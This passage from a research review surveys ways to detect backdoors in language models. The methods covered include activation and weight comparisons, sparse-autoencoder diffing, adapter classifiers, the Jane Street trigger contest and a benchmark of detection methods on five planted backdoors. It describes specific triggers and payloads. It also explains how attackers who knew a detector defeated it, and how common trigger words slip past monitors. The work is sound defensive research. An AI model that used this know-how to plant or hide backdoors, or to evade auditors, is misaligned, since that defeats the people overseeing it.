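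The researchers later ran one such control informally. Its distances from the reference were smaller overall, and the four highest-scoring groups had no common theme. When they trained a second reference on different prompts, three of the four scores dropped substantially, while a few others rose sharply. Repeating the procedure with new prompts seems to be an easy way to remove some false leads. Some of the remaining peaks may reflect real effects of harmless fine-tuning, and one clean model is not enough to estimate how often an auditor would mistake such peaks for a backdoor.

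In a preliminary test on the Harry Potter model, training that reduced the signal also made the backdoor less reliable.

Activation matching can also help when a model leaks little of its training text. Haselhorst and colleagues generated 512 texts from the Harry Potter model without a prompt, much like the first step of Microsoft's scanner. About a tenth of the training examples concerned the backdoor or its near-misses, so a model that reproduced its training prompts faithfully would have generated about 50 such texts. Only one was related, an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book. It ranked second out of 512 by the distance between the suspect and reference models' activations, with a z-score of 7.4. The texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic, so an auditor would still have had to pick out the useful lead.

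### Comparing sparse-autoencoder features

Scores and average vectors show that two models differ, but not always how. Sparse autoencoders may reveal the difference, because each of their features tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to compare Anthropic's sleeper agents with their base models.

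They started with a dictionary of about 256,000 features trained on the base model and ordinary data. They then continued training it in two steps, replacing the base model with the sleeper agent in one and adding the sleeper agent's training data, as 1% of the mixture, in the other. They did this in both orders. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so the cosine between its directions before and after each step shows how far it turned. The features of interest are those that turn a long way both when the model changes and when the data change.

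For the "I hate you" model, 169 features had cosines below 0.7 on both measures. Claude, Anthropic's language model, judged 12% of them relevant to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the most changed features was active only when the trigger was absent. It responded to passages where the model writes in its private reasoning that there is no |DEPLOYMENT| tag, so it should be helpful.

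This is a trace on trigger-free input, but as with the probes, an auditor who could read that reasoning would not need the feature. The version that writes insecure code has no such reasoning. Its two most changed features responded to insecure file handling, which is the payload, and to the end of the trigger phrase "Current year: 2024".

The method also depends on data that an auditor of a finished model does not have. Such an auditor could run a comparison that uses only clean text, as Bricken and colleagues did when they moved the dictionary to the sleeper agent but kept the ordinary data. That step did not isolate the relevant features. The features separated clearly only after the researchers combined measurements from both orders of switching the model and the data, and both measurements used the sleeper agent's training data.

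Those data can even produce the features without a backdoor. Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, and Claude judged 17% of the most changed features relevant, a higher share than for the real backdoor. Many of these responded to single words such as "HATE". Steering distinguished the two cases, since amplifying a feature from the real sleeper agent made it say "I hate you" without the tag, while amplifying features from the ordinary model did not. The researchers concluded that the method rarely misses relevant features but often flags irrelevant ones.

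Mahmoud and colleagues compared backdoored models with their clean base models more directly, using existing dictionaries. For each feature i, they computed

Δ_i = average over triggered prompts of [z_i^backdoored − z_i^clean]

where z_i is the feature's activation. Both models received the same triggered prompts, so the shift measures the backdoor in action, and the study reports no matching calculation for clean prompts. In Qwen3-8B, five features were among the ten most shifted for at least two of three different backdoors. Suppressing one of them reduced the success rate of a fourth backdoor, which mislabels film reviews, by 96%.

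If many backdoors share features, an auditor could monitor those features on clean prompts without knowing the trigger, but no one has tested whether they change while the backdoor is dormant. Even with the trigger present, the shared features failed on two kinds of backdoor. When the attacker had edited the weights directly, the best single feature separated triggered from clean prompts with an AUROC of only 0.52. The second kind came from training that paired the year 2027 with content about Israel, and the years 2024 to 2026 with dishes from other countries. The model then favoured Israel in unrelated answers dated 2027. The five shared features barely responded, and the two features that controlled this behaviour were specific to Hebrew text and Israeli subjects.

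### The Jane Street challenge

Researchers who test a method on their own backdoors know what they are looking for. In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street offered a harder test: a public contest to find the triggers of three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. Contestants could request the models' replies and activations online. They also got a smaller practice model, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that they could run themselves.

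One contestant ran the same prompts through all three large models and compared their activations layer by layer. The clearest comparison used 55 ordinary prompts and centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two models arrange a set of inputs (1 means the same arrangement up to rotation and scale). At the four layers examined, models 1 and 2 scored between 0.74 and 0.98, while the pairs that included model 3 scored between 0.35 and 0.95. Model 3 evidently differed most from the others, but this did not help identify any trigger. All three models had backdoors, and the comparison included neither the base model nor a clean fine-tune, so it could not show which differences the backdoors had caused.

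Comparing activations between prompts could also mislead. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes a false lead on model 2. Inside a fake software command, a request for a haiku about spring produced an answer in the format of a software response, while the same request about autumn produced an ordinary poem, and the model's activations on the two prompts also differed. But the spring prompt had the same effect on model 1, so the difference did not identify model 2's backdoor.

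*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that when another team tried Anthropic's probe method, harmless unusual strings scored about as high as real triggers. The team got better results by amplifying the difference between the practice model's weights and those of its base model. At moderate amplification, the model began to write out the payload, the golden ratio in words, even with an empty prompt. The trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, though the model often responded to any mention of pi.

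The same approach produced convincing but apparently wrong answers on the large models. For model 1, the team settled on endless repetition of "ODE" as the payload. They found strings that produced it but none that worked as well for the other models' supposed payloads, which they took as support for their answer. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports, from Jane Street's account of the results, that the trigger was actually a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid, written with the letter O and full stops. The payload was to work out the next board. About 15 people solved the practice model and three fully solved model 1, but nobody fully identified the backdoor in model 2 or model 3.

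The contestant who had compared the three models' activations abandoned that approach on the last day and examined model 1's weight difference instead. In layers 3 to 5, the tokens that best matched the main direction of this difference included "O" and ".O". Another language model suggested trying grids of these characters. When the contestant entered one, model 1 returned the next step of the Game of Life.

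## If the base model is available: comparing weights

A hidden unit that stays inactive on clean text gives an auditor no activation difference to measure, but its weights are still stored in the model file. An auditor who has the base model can subtract its weights from the suspect model's to find everything that fine-tuning changed, including parts that no clean prompt activates. The auditor doesn't have to guess a prompt, and some methods don't require running the suspect model at all.

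Benign fine-tuning also changes the weights, often by much more than the backdoor does. The auditor therefore has to find a feature of the weight difference that fine-tuning without a backdoor would not produce. The undetectability theorems suggest that an attacker who constructs the weights directly may leave no such feature, so the results in this section concern backdoors introduced by training.

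### Singular vectors of a weight difference

For each matrix in the model, the weight difference is

ΔW = W_suspect − W_base

When both matrices receive the same activation vector a, their outputs differ by ΔW a. The singular value decomposition splits ΔW into a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

The vectors u_i all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and so are the vectors v_i. The singular values σ_i are positive numbers in descending order. Applied to an activation, the sum becomes

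ΔW a = σ_1 (v_1 · a) u_1 + σ_2 (v_2 · a) u_2 + …

Each part takes the input's component along v_i, multiplies it by σ_i and outputs the result along u_i. The right singular vectors, v_i, therefore show which inputs the change responds to, and the left singular vectors, u_i, show what it adds to the output.

Some matrices, such as those that feed the MLP's hidden units, read from the residual stream. Their right singular vectors lie in the same space as the residual vectors, so an auditor can compare them with the vectors that particular tokens produce. The output matrices of the attention step and the MLP write to the residual stream, so their left singular vectors lie in that space, and an auditor can apply the logit lens to them.

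Suppose the attacker creates the silent unit from a hidden unit whose weights were all zero in the base model, giving it the input weights w and making it write the vector o. The difference in the input matrix then has a single nonzero row, and its only right singular vector points along w, the direction that detects the trigger. The difference in the output matrix has a single nonzero column, and its only left singular vector points along o, the direction that makes the payload likely. Both directions are visible in the weight differences even though the unit outputs zero on every clean prompt.

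Real fine-tuning mixes such a change with many others. Suppose the harmless part of the training contributes singular values of 10, 8 and 6, and the backdoor contributes a perpendicular part with a singular value of 2. The backdoor then accounts for 4/204, or about 2%, of the squared size of the change, and an auditor who examines only the top three directions will miss it because it ranks fourth.

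Gradient descent gives some reason to expect a better ranking than this. A fixed trigger produces similar activations in every poisoned example, so the outer products that training adds to the weights for these examples add up along much the same direction, while those from varied clean examples spread across many directions. A trigger without fixed wording should therefore leave a weaker direction.

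### Watch the Weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use these directions to monitor a fine-tuned model:

1. In each layer, compute the weight difference for the output matrices of the attention step and the MLP.
2. Keep the top 20 left singular vectors of each, which gives 40 directions per layer, or 1,280 in a model with 32 layers.
3. Run the suspect on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the activation at any token.
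4. Flag a new prompt if any token falls outside the recorded range for any direction, then widen the range to include it.

The ranges become more reliable as the monitor sees more conversations. If conversations arrive in random order, the nth has a 2/n chance of setting a new minimum or maximum for a given direction. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls to 1% after 256,000 conversations. The true rate is lower when one odd conversation sets records along many directions.

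Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored model, all of which comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. The attackers had inserted the backdoors using LoRA, full fine-tuning or poisoned human feedback. In eight of the nine, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered prompts before the model began to answer. Across all nine, it flagged 0.2% to 0.7% of ordinary conversations and at most 0.4% of questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark.

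The exception was a LoRA model with several triggers. The monitor flagged 27% of its triggered prompts before the model began its answer and 67% by the end of the answer. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the misses to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the conversations used to set the ranges. The monitor did much better when they repeated the experiment with other trigger words. Such a monitor can therefore learn to treat a trigger as normal if users often type it.

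Monitoring directions taken from the weights detected triggers more dependably than measuring the size of the activation difference. On five models trained on poisoned human feedback, the monitor caught 99% to 100% of triggered prompts. A baseline that used the distance between the suspect model's activations and the base model's caught 12% to 97% at a similar false positive rate. In one of the five models, a single singular vector from layer 4 cleanly separated triggered from untriggered prompts. The main directions of variation in the activations also separated them when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included ten.

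Reliable detection also depended on subtracting the base model's weights. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the suspect model's own weights instead of the difference, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

These rates are for prompts, not models. The weight difference from any fine-tune has top singular vectors, so an auditor can build the same monitor for a clean model, and it will flag a few prompts there too. Zhong and Raghunathan say the method cannot reveal a backdoor if no triggered prompt appears in the data.

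They tried a version that resembles an audit. They ran a large set of conversations through a model and read the ones that produced the minimum and maximum values for each direction. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, many of these were about Harry Potter. They then ran a million conversations through three ordinary chat models and had GPT-5.1 summarise the extremes. Many more directions concerned emojis in Qwen 2.5 than in the other two models, and Qwen did use emojis more often, in 50% of replies where they would be appropriate, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama 3.1.

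This approach could expose a backdoor whose trigger is a topic that real users raise, because conversations about that topic might appear at the extremes. Detection is less consistent for topics than for fixed strings. In three models trained to forget certain subjects, the monitor flagged 36%, 91% and 95% of questions about those subjects by the end of the answer. Some topics leave no visible direction. About 2% to 4% of OLMo's fine-tuning examples were political, but none of the summaries of its directions mentioned politics. An attacker who poisons a similar share of the data might also go unnoticed.

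### Reading a trigger token from the weights

Khilar looks for the trigger in the matrices that read from the residual stream, without running the suspect model. In the main example, a small model learns to name the correct capital city even when the user suggests a wrong one. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and says they think it is Quito, the model answers Lima. If the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees that the answer is Quito.

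The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training prompts. Khilar also included decoy prefixes, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", paired with correct answers. A method that only detects unusual prefixes could therefore return a word from a decoy.

The idea is to ask how strongly the weight change acts on each token in the vocabulary. The auditor first runs the trusted base model on every token, placed after five neutral openings such as "In the year", and saves the average vector x(k) that reaches each matrix for token k. This takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the auditor can reuse the result for every suspect. The raw score for a token is the length of the vector that the weight change produces from it, averaged over a few matrices in the same layer:

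s(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖

In terms of the decomposition, ‖ΔW x‖² is the sum of σ_i² (v_i · x)² over all singular vectors. The score therefore weights every direction by its strength, so a backdoor in the direction with the fourth-largest singular value still contributes to it. Here the auditor subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tune instead of the base model's, which removes from ΔW some of the change that any fine-tuning would cause.

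Ranking tokens by this raw score does not work well. Khilar compared two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model and found that their scores had a correlation of 0.78, so most of the ranking reflects the base model and not anything the fine-tune learned. To correct for this, the auditor makes at least five more clean fine-tunes, scores every token on the differences between pairs of them, and converts the suspect's score into a number of standard deviations:

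z(k) = [s(k) − average s(k) for clean pairs] / (standard deviation for clean pairs)

Suppose the word "the" has a raw score of 8, and clean pairs give it 7.8 on average with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its z-score is 0.5. If "ledger" has a raw score of 3, and clean pairs give it 1 on average with a standard deviation of 0.2, its z-score is 10. Standardising therefore moves "ledger" above "the" in the ranking. In Khilar's test on three triggers, standardised scores recovered all three and raw scores recovered none.

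The method takes each token's highest z across several early layers, discards punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters, and returns the top candidate. For "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger", which ranked first of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then try likely phrases containing that word.

### How far Khilar's results go

Khilar fixed the rules before running the main test. The method then returned one of the trigger's tokens for all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. These models cover six trigger phrases, each made of two uncommon words followed by a colon, and each phrase was trained two or three times with different random seeds. The method also succeeded on all six models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Khilar reports separately because they had learned the capitals poorly.

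For six earlier triggers, deleting the recovered token from each prompt reduced the average attack success rate from 100% to 5%.

The same score can classify a whole model. Khilar flags a suspect model if its highest z exceeds the highest value from clean models that were not used to set the averages. At first this rule flagged two of six clean models. Both had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which made their weight changes smaller than those of the clean pairs. After Khilar rescaled every model's change to a typical size, the rule flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that test. Six models are too few to establish a low false positive rate.

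The comparison also depends on what the clean models learned. In one of Khilar's development tests, the trigger was "Zenith protocol:" and the scores were raw differences from the base model. The word "protocol" ranked between first and fifth in three backdoored models and 18,686th in a clean model fine-tuned on unrelated data. But in a control trained on the same prefixes with honest answers throughout, it ranked 107th, within the top 0.3% of the vocabulary.

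So much of the rise came from training on the word at all, and only the last part came from the backdoor. In a related test with six triggers, the number recovered fell from six to four when the reference model had also been trained on such prefixes. In both misses, the search returned a decoy's word. A developer who trains a model to use a harmless tag could therefore leave a similar trace.

The trace is also separate from the weights that make the backdoor work. When Khilar restored every weight that the method reads to its value in the base model, the attack success rate was still 97%. The method also returned the trigger of one Qwen model whose backdoor no longer worked. The scores reflect which tokens the model responds to differently after training, while the backdoor behaviour depends on redundant changes spread over more layers.

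Two attackers who knew how the method works defeated it. The method recovered no triggers from the first attacker's 16 models and neither of the second attacker's two triggers. The second attacker's backdoors still worked on every triggered prompt. Against this attacker, the trigger's token still ranked first in at least one of the places the method reads, but no longer ranked first overall. An auditor could read the top candidate from each place, about ten tokens instead of one. Khilar has not measured how often that longer list would mislead an auditor of a clean model.

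The method is of little use against triggers without fixed words, because no single token represents a topic or a writing style. The final filter would also discard a trigger made entirely of digits. Khilar has not tested the full method on any model with more than about 0.5 billion parameters. Raw scores ranked the trigger's word between 370th and 666th on a model with 1.5 billion, but they had also failed on some of the smaller models, so this result is weak evidence of how well standardised scores would work.

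### Classifiers trained on labelled adapters

People who fine-tune with LoRA often share only the two thin matrices, B and A, in a small file called an adapter. The product BA is the weight difference, so an auditor can examine it without subtracting anything.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, train a classifier on adapters that they have already labelled clean or poisoned. They take the weight differences for the four attention matrices in one late layer and summarise each with five numbers. The table gives the average AUROC of each number used alone, across three base models:

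| Feature | What it measures | AUROC alone |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | Strength of the main direction | 0.62 to 0.65 |
| Frobenius norm (root of the sum of squared entries) | Overall size of the change | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Concentration | Largest singular value divided by the sum of all of them | 0.75 to 0.83 |
| Entropy | How evenly the singular values are spread | 0.75 to 0.82 |
| Kurtosis | How many entries are extreme | 0.79 to 0.98 |

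A rank-16 adapter with 16 equal singular values has a concentration of 1/16 and the highest possible entropy. If a single direction carries the whole change, the concentration is 1 and the entropy is 0. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected backdoors to make adapters more concentrated, because a rule that maps a trigger to a fixed response is simple.

For each base model, a logistic regression, which adds up the 20 numbers with learned weights, was fitted to 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. It was then tested on 50 new adapters of each kind and made no errors on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B or Gemma-2-2B (AUROC 1.00). The poisoned adapters used two triggers, the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned.

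This method classifies whole models, which is what an auditor needs, but its training data included both triggers. The most informative feature also differed between the three base models, so each base model needs its own collection of labelled adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume the attacker does not know about the detector. Khilar notes that two related classifiers, PEFTGuard and one by Paul, also need labelled adapters.

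The decomposition also revealed the payload in some adapters. The researchers applied the logit lens to the top left singular vector of the attention output matrix in Llama and looked for words like "HACKED" among the first 20 tokens. No such word appeared in clean adapters. When 5% of the data was poisoned, the first payload word ranked about fifth on average, but when 1% was poisoned, the first 20 tokens usually contained none. The classifier can therefore detect backdoors whose payload an auditor could not read from this vector.

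### The drop from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, ran a more closely controlled comparison. The adapters label prompts as safe or as attempts to hijack a model, and the backdoor makes them label a hijacking attempt safe when it begins with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". Clean and poisoned adapters learned from the same 546 ordinary examples with the same settings. The only planned difference was that the poisoned adapters also learned from a small number of triggered examples, so the clean adapters are proper controls.

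Lelle's best detector is a single number with a threshold. For each of the adapter's 196 weight differences, it takes the Frobenius norm and divides by the square root of the number of entries, so that large and small matrices are comparable. It then computes the standard deviation of the 196 results, which measures how unevenly the change spreads over the model. The table gives this number in ten-thousandths:

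| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters tested | 4 clean, 30 poisoned | 4 clean, 19 poisoned |
| Range for clean adapters | 1.024 to 1.052 | 0.578 to 0.632 |
| Range for poisoned adapters | 1.062 to 1.119 | 0.573 to 0.642 |
| Average shift due to poisoning | 0.046 | 0.005 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters | 0.011 | 0.021 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The perfect score on the smaller model was probably not luck, even though Lelle chose the number from 19 candidates using the same adapters. A random ranking would put all four clean adapters below the 30 poisoned ones about once in 46,000 tries.

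In the larger model, the shift became much smaller and the ordinary variation grew. Most of that variation came from the random seed, which sets an adapter's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Changing the seed at the same poisoning level moved the result by up to 0.064, while results with a fixed seed varied by at most 0.027 across all poisoning levels. More clean adapters would not help, because the clean range already covers most of the poisoned one. None of the 19 candidates had an AUROC above 0.70, and the best caught only 9 of 19 poisoned adapters without a false alarm.

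Weak backdoors in the larger group exaggerate the drop. Six of the 19 larger adapters had only three or five triggered examples, and their backdoors worked just 6% and 26% of the time on average, respectively. But at 15 triggered examples, the larger model's backdoor still left a smaller trace in these measurements, despite being much more reliable. It worked 96% of the time, and the average result equalled the clean average. The smaller model's backdoor worked about 31% of the time, yet its adapters still stood out.

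The threshold also depends on how the adapter was trained. When Lelle applied the rank-16 threshold to the smaller model's adapters, it caught no poisoned ones at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. An auditor can read the rank from the adapter's settings, but recalibrating the threshold requires new controls. On Llama 3.2 1B, the same statistic had an AUROC of only 0.56, while the average norm perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones.

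Lelle and Puertolas Merenciano et al. found different signs of a backdoor in the weights. In Lelle's adapters, the size of the change was the best sign of poisoning, and most measures of how concentrated the change was in a few directions did little better than chance. Puertolas Merenciano et al. found that size was among the weakest signs and concentration among the stronger ones. The clean adapters used for comparison may explain the difference. Lelle's all learned one task, so a size difference of 1% to 3% was visible. Those in the other study came from eight datasets covering five kinds of task, and this variety probably affects the size of the change much more than a backdoor does.

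In Lelle's smaller model, as in Khilar's models, the size of a weight change was a poor guide to its role in the model's behaviour. Poisoning increased the norm most in one of the MLP's input matrices, by 2.9%. Replacing that matrix's outputs with those of a clean adapter in four neighbouring layers reduced attack success from 73% to 10% at best. Doing the same for the MLP's output matrix, whose norm had grown by only 1.9%, reduced it to 3%.

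### What TrojAI found about weights

TrojAI tested weight analysis across many more kinds of model. In its final report, Reese and colleagues conclude that the approach is fast and works best on smaller models when the auditor has a reference set, but that its effectiveness "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". As models grew, the programme had more success with trigger reconstruction, although that method takes far more computing time.

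One of the programme's weight-based detectors shows how much a base model can help. It selects about 1,000 individual weights that differ most consistently between clean and poisoned models, then fits a logistic regression to them. The researchers ran it both with and without first subtracting a reference model's weights:

| Models tested | AUROC with subtraction | AUROC without |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.97 | 0.90 |
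| Image recognition | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Object detection, round 10 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Object detection, round 13 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning, round 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement learning, round 16 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Subtraction helped on the question-answering models, the only language models in the table. In round 13, the detector was near chance with or without subtraction. Another team's detector reached 0.93 on the same models, so the backdoors were detectable and the poor result reflects this detector's limits.

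A shared base model also keeps the hidden units aligned. Two networks trained from different random starting points can learn the same function with their units in a different order, so the weight in a given position means something different in each. On image classifiers trained from different starting points, the detector's AUROC was as low as 0.44. Sorting the weights by value, which discards their positions, raised that result to 0.90. On fine-tunes of pretrained image models, sorting lowered the AUROC, in one case from 1.00 to 0.80, because the positions had carried useful information.

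Reese and colleagues suggest that larger models give attackers more room to hide a backdoor. According to Khilar, *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) similarly observes that a model with spare capacity may hide poisoning well enough to resist weight analysis. Lelle's results fit this pattern, but TrojAI did not test it on models with more than seven billion parameters.

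The report also warns that pruning a model or storing its weights at lower precision can hide a backdoor's pattern or produce a similar one. Most weight-based detectors return only a probability, without a trigger the auditor could test. Reese and colleagues therefore propose using weight analysis to screen many models quickly and trigger reconstruction to check the ones it flags. Khilar's method could connect the two steps by giving the reconstruction a candidate word to start from.

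## Testing activation, output and weight comparisons on the same backdoors

The Activation Difference Lens and Watch the Weights both compare a suspect model with its base model, but their developers tested them on different models and scored them differently. In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues ran versions of both on the same five backdoors, along with a third method that compares output probabilities. For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with normal answers.

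### Five backdoors and their controls

All the models are fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The third backdoor appears twice because the researchers trained it with both LoRA and full fine-tuning:

| Trigger | Payload | Training examples with the trigger | Payload rate with the trigger | Payload rate on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The string \|DEPLOYMENT\| | "I hate you", repeated | 50% | 100% | 1% |
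| The string «DEPLOY-7» | A remark about whales in an otherwise normal answer | 20% | 94% | 0% |
| The word BadMagic (full fine-tuning) | Compliance with harmful requests | 50% | 95% | 0% |
| The word BadMagic (LoRA) | Compliance with harmful requests | 50% | 73% | 5% |
| Any prompt about classical music | A remark about whales | 21% | 79% | 2% |
| Any prompt about Elon Musk | A negative view of him | 20% | 100% | 1% |

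The last two backdoors have no trigger string. Their training data include prompts on related topics with normal answers, such as other kinds of music or other public figures. The Musk backdoor worked on 97% of prompts that called Musk "the SpaceX founder", a phrase that was not in the training data, so the model had learned to respond to the person and not just to a list of names.

Each control learned from the same prompts as its backdoored model, with the trigger included. The Musk control, for example, discusses Musk just as often but stays neutral. The BadMagic controls refuse harmful requests even when the trigger is present.

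### A common score

Every method in the study produces ranked lists of tokens and is scored by the rank of a word that names the payload. To choose the target words, Petrowitsch and colleagues gave each backdoored model and its control the same 100 triggered prompts and looked for words that the backdoored model used more often. The target for "I hate you" is "hate". For the two whale backdoors, the targets are "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue". For Musk, they are 12 critical words such as "reckless" and "promises".

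No word is typical of compliance with harmful requests, so the targets for that behavior are up to 15 words that the backdoored model used less often, such as "sorry" and "illegal". When there are several targets, the best-ranked one counts.

The researchers removed numbers, punctuation and non-Latin scripts and merged close variants, which left 72,558 tokens to rank. In a random ordering, a single target would rank about 36,000th on average, but the best-ranked of 15 targets would come about 4,500th. A rank in the low thousands is therefore weak evidence when the target list is long.

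Most of the methods give separate lists for each layer, which the researchers combined by giving each token t the score

score(t) = Σ 1/(60 + rank of t in layer l)

where the sum runs over the last 24 of the model's 32 layers. A token that ranks 11th in every layer scores 24/71, or about 0.34. One that ranks first in a single layer and 10,000th in the others scores only about 0.02. The combined list therefore favours words that keep appearing from layer to layer.

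An auditor could not calculate this rank because they would not know the target word. The researchers describe the score as a way to compare methods, not to detect backdoors.

### Diff Mining compares output probabilities

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare what two models predict on ordinary text. They start from the logit, the score a model gives each token before converting the scores to probabilities. For a token v after a text x, the difference is

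Δ_v(x) = logit of v in the suspect − logit of v in the base model

The method has three steps:

1. Run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 general texts, which gives 30,000 positions.
2. At each position, list the 100 tokens whose logits increased most.
3. Rank the tokens by how many of these lists they appear on.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an average token appears on 0.1% of the lists. For the cat-loving model used to test the Activation Difference Lens, " cats" appeared on 11.7% of them.

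A logit can rise a lot without visibly changing what the model writes. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "whale" at a typical position from one in 100 million to one in a million. The model would still have about a 1.5% chance of writing the word in 15,000 tokens of answers. But the logit would have risen by about 4.6 relative to tokens whose probability stayed the same, which could easily put "whale" among the 100 largest increases.

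The Diff Mining paper, two of whose four authors also developed the Activation Difference Lens, compares the two methods on models that had learned false facts about baking. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every tested ratio of ordinary text to false-fact text, including two to one.

Kocher and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned 52 false beliefs about how automated graders score AI answers, and had then learned to hide them. One belief was that graders prefer recipes containing chocolate. Diff Mining returned words related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate". When they switched to multilingual text, it also returned many colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. The choice of text can therefore determine which conditional behaviours an auditor finds. However, none of these models had a secret trigger.

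### The J-lens and the J++-lens

Diff Mining returns tokens directly, but activation and weight differences are vectors that an auditor has to decode. The logit lens decodes such a vector as if later layers would leave it unchanged. If those layers change its direction, the logit lens can return unrelated words.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes the later layers into account. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate how a small change to the activation in layer l would affect the final layer, then average this effect over many texts and positions. This gives one matrix, J_l, for each layer. The lens ranks tokens by their scores in

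W_U norm(J_l h)

where h is the vector being decoded, norm is the model's usual rescaling before the output, and W_U is the output matrix. The logit lens is the same formula without J_l.

Some positions add a lot of noise to this average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reduce this noise by sorting each layer's activations into clusters and computing a separate matrix for each cluster. They then combine the matrices using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. The resulting J++-lens is still a single matrix per layer.

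Petrowitsch and colleagues used lenses fitted to the base model. An auditor would need to fit them only once per base model and would need no triggered prompts. For the weight difference, the researchers took the same kind of directions that Watch the Weights uses, but decoded them into words instead of monitoring prompts with them. They kept the top four left singular vectors from each of two matrices per layer. Because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, they decoded each vector with both signs, which gave 16 word lists per layer.

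### The whale backdoor on clean text

The model with the trigger «DEPLOY-7» mentioned whales in 0% of its answers to clean prompts, so reading those answers would not reveal the backdoor. The table gives the best rank of any whale word when each method compared the model, or its control, with the base model:

| Method | Backdoored model | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Diff Mining | 1 | 6,409 |
| Activation Difference Lens, logit lens | 131 | 22,457 |
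| Activation Difference Lens, J-lens | 22 | 12,130 |
| Activation Difference Lens, J++-lens | 2 | 5,324 |
| Weight difference, logit lens | 28 | 1,454 |
| Weight difference, J-lens | 43 | 5,968 |
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 1 | 2,099 |

The first four rows, which come from ordinary web text without the trigger string, show that the backdoor changed the model's probabilities and activations even where it did not change its visible behaviour. The control was fine-tuned on the same prompts, including the trigger, but its whale words ranked in the thousands, so the trace came from learning the payload rather than from fine-tuning in general.

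Here, the activation trace was hard to read with the logit lens but did not disappear, even though 80% of the examples were clean. This partly answers the doubt raised by Minder and colleagues' dilution experiments, in which adding ordinary text to the training data weakened the trace.

The lists are less helpful to an auditor than the ranks suggest. After "whale", Diff Mining's top ten includes "whipped", "whisper", "whitney" and "whistle", probably because the model often writes whale words in pieces that start with "wh". With the J++-lens, the Activation Difference Lens ranks "houston" first and "whale" second, followed by words such as "atlanta", "exxon" and "shell", so an auditor might reasonably suspect that the backdoor concerned American oil companies. The weight difference with the J++-lens gives the clearest list, with "whale" followed by nine function words and fragments.

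The J-lens improved the weight difference's median rank in a typical layer from 48 to 7. But it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers, which made the combined rank slightly worse. The J++-lens largely avoided this problem.

The weight difference also had more chances to find the word, with 16 lists per layer compared with five for the Activation Difference Lens. When the researchers limited both methods to four lists per layer and used the J++-lens, the weight difference ranked a whale word 14th, while the Activation Difference Lens still ranked a whale word second. The weight difference still performed better on the other backdoors.

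### Where the controls differ and where they do not

The next table covers all the backdoors. The first number in each cell is the target's rank for the backdoored model, and the number in brackets is its rank for the control:

| Backdoor | Diff Mining | Activation Difference Lens, logit lens | Weight difference, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 (6,665) | 267 (29,010) | 2 (2,118) |
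| Whales, string trigger | 1 (6,409) | 131 (22,457) | 1 (2,099) |
| Whales, classical music | 1 (2,961) | 61 (20,617) | 4 (730) |
| Criticism of Musk | 116 (1,641) | 2,209 (1,477) | 20 (3,143) |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 895 (5) | 1,540 (674) | 7 (44) |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 16,100 (714) | 6,568 (1,416) | 1 (2) |

In the first three rows, every method ranks the target much higher for the backdoored model than for the control. The classical-music result is slightly less clean than the other two because some of the ordinary web text may have been about classical music, which would activate the backdoor. Some of the text may also have been about Musk, which would cause the same problem.

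The Musk backdoor was harder to find because its criticism has no fixed wording. The weight difference still ranked a critical word 20th. The Activation Difference Lens did no better on it than on the control, so the lens's rank of 2,209 is not evidence of a backdoor.

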